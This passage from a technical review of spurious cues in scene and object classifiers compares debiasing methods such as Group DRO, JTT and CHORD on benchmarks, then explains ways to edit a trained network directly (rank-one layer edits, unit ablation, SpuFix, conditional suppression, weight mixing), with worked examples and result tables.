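
| Method | Cues labelled in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
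| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| LfF | None | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| DebiAN | None | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

When trained using Group DRO with labels for only one cue, the network relied less on that cue but more than twice as much on the other. Balancing the groups makes the labelled cue useless for lowering the loss, but the other cue still predicts the correct class 95% of the time and is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a car. With labels for both cues, the accuracy drops for both cues shrank, but average accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

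JTT's results depend on when its first network stops training. After one pass through the pictures, the ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. Stopping early therefore produces mistakes that mainly reveal the background cue, while stopping later gives more weight to the object, and no single stopping point reveals both cues well.

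DebiAN performed almost exactly like ordinary training on UrbanCars. Because UrbanCars has two strong cues that an effective method should find, this result makes DebiAN's small gain on scenes less convincing.

Restyling can have side effects too. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that networks use it as evidence for "carton". Adding a watermark to test photographs of cartons raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points. It raised the accuracy of a network trained on restyled pictures by 52 points, possibly because painting over the surfaces left the watermark among the clearer things in the picture. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs of cartons, so the difference between the two networks' gains amounts to six photographs, and some of the smaller increases in the study amount to just one.

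Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did much better on UrbanCars, with drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration to the pictures, such as a swapped background or object, and another layer estimates how much weight to give each one for a given photograph. It needs no labels for the cues, but somebody has to know what the cues are and how to alter them. For Places, the list of cues would be long and probably incomplete.

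### Several views of the same pictures

CHORD, a 2026 method from Li, Liu and colleagues, uses other networks to look for unknown cues, because a cue that is hard to separate in one network's features may stand out in another's. It starts with a trained network and several others, such as CLIP, that learned from different data or by different methods. In each network's features, it finds pictures that lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. In the original network, it then shrinks the differences between these outliers and the rest of their class, and checks which outliers move back to the right class. It gives those pictures more weight when refitting the last layer.

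CHORD reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds without group labels, about the same as DFR with them. Part of this accuracy may come from refitting the last layer on the benchmark's validation pictures. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds, unlike the other three standard benchmarks, has a different mix of groups in its held-out pictures than in training. That difference cannot explain a similar result on celebrity faces, where worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 89.1%. Replacing the other networks' outliers with random ones lowered that figure to 75.3%, so those networks' features contribute to the result.

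Li, Liu and colleagues also tested one speech model with five definitions of the groups, based on the speaker's sex, race and age. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy under every definition, on average from 59.6% to 67.0%. Group DRO with race labels lowered it from 59.5% to 48.4% for groups defined by sex and race together. They ran Group DRO only once per definition and did not tune it, so it might do better in a fuller test. But this test is closer to the situation with scenes, where nobody can be sure which cue to measure.

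Good results on one benchmark often don't carry over to others. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) found no method that was best across all the datasets and strengths of bias it tested. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted ImageNet objects at several sizes onto other backgrounds. On random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 recognised 46.6% of objects that filled a quarter of the picture, but 8.7% of those that filled a sixteenth. Existing methods for reducing reliance on backgrounds helped little once the size and position of the objects changed. In scenes, the proper cue can be just as small, such as a strip of cave roof above a wide pool.

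Methods that only reweight photographs also need some bias-conflicting ones. If every swimming hole in a collection had green water, DebiAN's discoverer would have no blue ones to put in a second group, and Group DRO would have an empty group with no loss to reduce. Blue examples could come from new photographs or from recoloured copies of the old ones, provided the recolouring left no traces for the network to learn.

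## Editing a network that is already trained

Retraining takes many photographs in which the cue doesn't match the label. Editing a network directly, by changing only a few of its weights or features, can take just one recoloured photograph. But someone has to know what the cue is, and the edit may affect other categories that use the same weights.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known method began with image generators. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated one layer of a generator as a store that links input patterns to output patterns. At each position in the image, the layer receives a list of numbers, the key k. It multiplies the key by a grid of weights W to produce another list, the value v:

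v = W k

In one example from Bau and colleagues, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304. Similar things in different images have similar keys, so changing the value for one key changes how the network handles that kind of thing everywhere. With one such change, they made a generator of church pictures draw trees growing out of the towers.

Santurkar and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers. Suppose that a network fails on swimming holes with blue water. The edit would have four steps:

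1. Take a photograph of a swimming hole with green water and make a copy with blue water.
2. Run the copy through the network as far as the chosen layer, and record the keys where the water is.
3. Run the original through the same layer, and record the values at those positions.
4. Change W so that the keys from the copy produce the values from the original.

None of these steps uses the photograph's label. After the edit, later layers receive the same input for blue water as for green water. The network may still rely on green water to predict "swimming hole", so it could still misclassify a scene with black water.

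Many different changes to W would achieve step 4. The method chooses the one that disturbs the other stored links least:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the key to change, and C is the sum of k kᵀ over the keys of many photographs, which records how common each pattern is. Λ is a column of numbers that sets how far each output moves. A column times a row gives a "rank-one" matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. For a layer that only multiplies,

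Λ = (v* − W k*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

where v* is the desired value. Real layers apply further steps after the multiplication, so the program fixes the direction C⁻¹k* and searches for Λ by gradient descent.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the first number in each key measures water and the second measures blueness. The layer outputs both numbers unchanged. The photographs used to calculate C contain four patches of non-blue water, each with the key (1, 0), and one patch of blue sky, with the key (0, 1). Blue water has the key (1, 1), and the edit should give it the value of non-blue water, (1, 0).

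C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1). The current output for blue water, (1, 1), has to change by (0, −1). Dividing this change by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is 1.25, gives Λ = (0, −0.8). The new W has rows (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.2).

| Pattern | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Blue water | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Non-blue water | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) |
| Blue sky | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |

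Blue water now has exactly the intended value, and the common pattern, non-blue water, has hardly changed. Most of the unintended change is to the rare pattern, blue sky, which loses 80% of its blueness. If sky had been as common as non-blue water, each would have changed by 0.5. The method therefore protects other uses of a cue only to the extent that they are common in the photographs used to compute C. A real layer has hundreds of numbers per key, which makes patterns easier to separate.

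### Tests on a Places network

Santurkar and colleagues tested this on several networks, including their Places365 ResNet-18. They restyled one concept at a time, as in their sensitivity tests, and made each edit with three or ten pairs of photographs from a single category. They then counted errors on other restyled photographs, using only those that the network had labelled correctly before the restyling:

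share of errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

If restyling causes 50 errors and 35 remain after the edit, the share corrected is 30%. The share is negative if the edit causes more errors than it corrects. The researchers chose the layer and other settings separately for each combination of concept and style, and allowed overall accuracy to fall by at most 0.25 points.

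For comparison, they fine-tuned the network, training it further on the restyled photographs with their correct labels. Both methods corrected many errors in the category that supplied the examples, even when the test used a different sample of the style, such as another wood texture. In other categories that contained the same concept, editing with only three pairs often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, in both this ResNet-18 and an ImageNet VGG16. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected in those categories, probably because all the training examples had one label, so the network could lower its loss by giving that label to anything in the new style.

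Without the rank-one limit, edits corrected far fewer errors, presumably because the layer fitted the few examples too closely. Matching the values across the whole image worked better than matching them only where the concept appeared, perhaps because this kept the rest of the image at its old values.

These results show that an edit can repair errors caused by restyling. They are weaker evidence about spurious cues in ordinary scene photographs, because the tests on Places did not measure them. Santurkar and colleagues also manually removed cases where the concept was essential to the category, which are the cases where an edit is most likely to do harm.

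The limit of 0.25 points still allows severe damage to a single category. Each category counts for 1/365 of overall accuracy, so a network that is right 54% of the time could lose every correct answer in an average category and fall by only 0.15 points overall.

### Snowy roads and paper labels

Two further tests used real photographs, but neither used a scene network. In the first, Santurkar and colleagues edited an ImageNet VGG16 to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. Their only example was a picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with snow. The edit improved accuracy on Flickr photographs of several other classes in snow, including fire engines, school buses and motor scooters, although each class had only about 20 photographs. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help.

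Santurkar and colleagues also checked 246 ImageNet test photographs that contained snow. The edit lowered accuracy on them from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three photographs. The small drop is reassuring for ImageNet, where few classes depend on snow. But Places has categories for ski slopes and ski resorts, and a network that treated snow as road could do much worse on them. The researchers warn against this edit where snow is essential to a class.

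The second test involved a spurious cue. A CLIP model labelled household objects "iPod" when they had a piece of paper with that word on them. A single edit that mapped the word to a blank area corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning the later layers corrected most of them, but made the network associate the word with "teapot", the label of the training example.

### Choosing the layer

The rank-one method edits one layer, and the best layer varies from case to case. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, choose the layer by comparing a photograph that contains the cue with a cleaned copy. They estimate how much of the change in the network's output passes through each layer in a direction that the edit could alter. They edit the layer with the highest estimate, then repeat the process until the gap between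 the two outputs is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

They also explain that an edit is safe only if C contains the pattern that the new key represents, because otherwise C cannot separate that key from the old ones. C may only partly capture a style that never appeared in the photographs used to compute it, and the edit can then disturb unrelated links. Spurious cues suit this kind of edit better than new styles do, because the network learned them from photographs in which they appear.

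To test the method, Yang and colleagues added a meaningless pattern to some training photographs of one ImageNet class. The gap in the table is the network's accuracy on test photographs of that class with the pattern minus its accuracy without it.

| Network | Clean photographs of the class (%) | Gap (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.25 | 10.41 | 69.04 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned photographs | 64.58 | 10.41 | 68.18 |
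| Last layer edited with one | 81.25 | 6.25 | 67.64 |
| Chosen layers edited with one | 81.66 | 4.17 | 67.50 |
| Chosen layers edited with 20 | 81.25 | 2.08 | 68.94 |

Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have about 48 photographs. Each would account for 2.08 points, so the smaller differences between methods mean little. On medical pictures of skin, where coloured patches occur naturally beside harmless marks, editing with ten cleaned photographs reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5. Painting out a patch is easy, but removing the water's colour from a scene photograph means choosing another colour, which may also be a cue.

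### Switching off a unit

A simpler edit is to switch a unit off. In the ski-resort test by Bau and colleagues, switching off the 20 most important units lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

Most of that small drop must have come from categories other than ski resorts. A fall of 0.7 points over 365 categories adds up to about 256 points of category accuracy, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these. In the reverse experiment, which left only those 20 units in the layer, the network still separated ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy over all categories was 2.1%.

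*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that removing a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and 15% for "bedroom", two categories for which a bed is a proper cue.

Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important to many categories. This makes it harder to remove a spurious cue, because the units that are easiest to name are often ones the network also uses to recognise other scenes.

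Fixing a unit at its average activity disrupts the network less than switching it off. Suppose a unit that responds to non-blue water has an average activity of 0.8 in green swimming holes and 0.1 in blue ones, and a class weight of 2. It adds 1.6 to the swimming-hole score for green pools and 0.2 for blue ones. Switching it off removes this difference, but also makes every swimming hole more likely to be classified as something else. If 80% of the pools are green, the unit's average activity is 0.66, and fixing it at that value adds 1.32 to the score for both kinds of pool.

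### Correcting the score of one category

An edit can also leave the units alone and change only how one category uses them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for ImageNet with a method called SpuFix. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activity by its class weight and looked for combinations of these products that varied most among the class's training photographs. The class score is then a constant plus the contributions of these components:

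score = constant + α(1) + α(2) + …

People inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours in all. They marked 322 components in 233 classes as spurious, including the bird feeders and graffiti that Chen and colleagues' search later flagged too. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of a marked component whenever it is positive:

new score = old score − sum of max(α, 0) over the marked components

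If green water adds 2.5 to a swimming-hole score of 9, the correction lowers the score to 6.5. If the water is blue and the component contributes −1, the correction leaves the score unchanged. The correction could therefore stop a network from mistaking other scenes with green water for swimming holes, but it would not help the network recognise swimming holes with blue water.

To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the object. They measured how well the network's probability for the class separated these from photographs of the class. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random photograph of the class gets a higher probability than a random photograph with only the feature, so a perfect score is 1.

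| Network | Accuracy before and after (%) | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 57.4 → 56.8 | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 → 84.8 | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 86.0 → 85.9 | 0.917 → 0.925 |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit, because Neuhaus and colleagues found the test photographs by ranking a large collection on the same components that SpuFix corrects in this ResNet-50. The other networks are a fairer test. They gained much less, though they also had less room to improve.

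### Damping a feature in a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the test from SpuFix but needs less data to find the spurious feature. For each of seven ImageNet classes with a known spurious cue, the researchers traced the label of one photograph back through the transformer's features, identified the spurious one and suppressed it.

The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and accuracy on ImageNet changed from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which used all the training photographs of each class, reached an AUC of 0.917 with the same final accuracy. One feature from one photograph thus gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. However, the researchers already knew what to look for in these classes, and the study does not report how suppressing graffiti or a bird feeder affected other classes whose photographs contain them.

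### When another category needs the cue

A cue such as snow may be spurious for one category and essential to another. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes would remove that shortcut, but the network needs stripes to recognise zebras. Even when a cue is not needed to recognise any other category, the direction that represents it in the network may carry other useful information.

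One method suppresses a cue only when a condition holds, for instance when the network's initial prediction is a category known to depend on that cue. In a test on medical pictures of skin, some of which contained plasters, pen marks or reflections, suppressing all three cues in every picture lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures from 83.3% to 61.0%. Suppressing them only for the diagnoses they were associated with left accuracy at 83.3%. When every test picture had an added reflection, accuracy was 50.1% with no correction, 45.1% with constant suppression and 59.5% with conditional suppression.

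In Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18, such a rule could suppress the unit for ice and igloos when the first answer is "clean room" and leave it active for real igloos. The rule has to be attached to the category the network predicts first. If blue water makes a network mistake a swimming hole for a grotto, a correction attached only to "swimming hole" would never run, because the first answer is "grotto". Bareeva and colleagues also found that conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should.

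Changing a class weight is another way to limit an edit to one category. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes only the last-layer weight that contributes most to the unwanted behaviour. It also argues that some apparently spurious correlations can help a network, depending on the photographs it will be used on. Anyone editing a scene network therefore has to decide beforehand where the cue is unreliable, as well as which categories are wrongly predicted from it.

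### Measuring side effects

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to an edit's side effects, as the bed unit shows. To find the side effects of an edit to snow, one would compare each category's accuracy before and after the edit, both on all its photographs and on the snowy ones alone. Any change for ski slopes or igloos would then be visible instead of being averaged over 365 categories.

An edit can also do damage that ordinary test photographs do not reveal. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, edited ImageNet networks and tested them on altered pictures, such as blurred ones. They measured two effects:

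change on the original task = accuracy of the edited network on altered pictures − accuracy of the unedited network on the same pictures

change in the edit's effect = accuracy on altered pictures of the edited kind − accuracy on unaltered ones

For the snow edit, the first figure uses blurred pictures from every class and the second uses blurred vehicles on snow. Both figures were negative for every editing method compared, and the size of the loss depended on the method and the layer. The second figure is harder to interpret, because blurring also makes pictures harder for an unedited network to recognise.

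Brown and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing the old and new weights:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × W + α × W′

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the full edit. Values in between often kept much of the benefit and did less harm, and the best results came from fine-tuning a single layer and then mixing. A researcher editing a scene network could raise α in small steps and stop when any category that needs the cue starts to lose accuracy.
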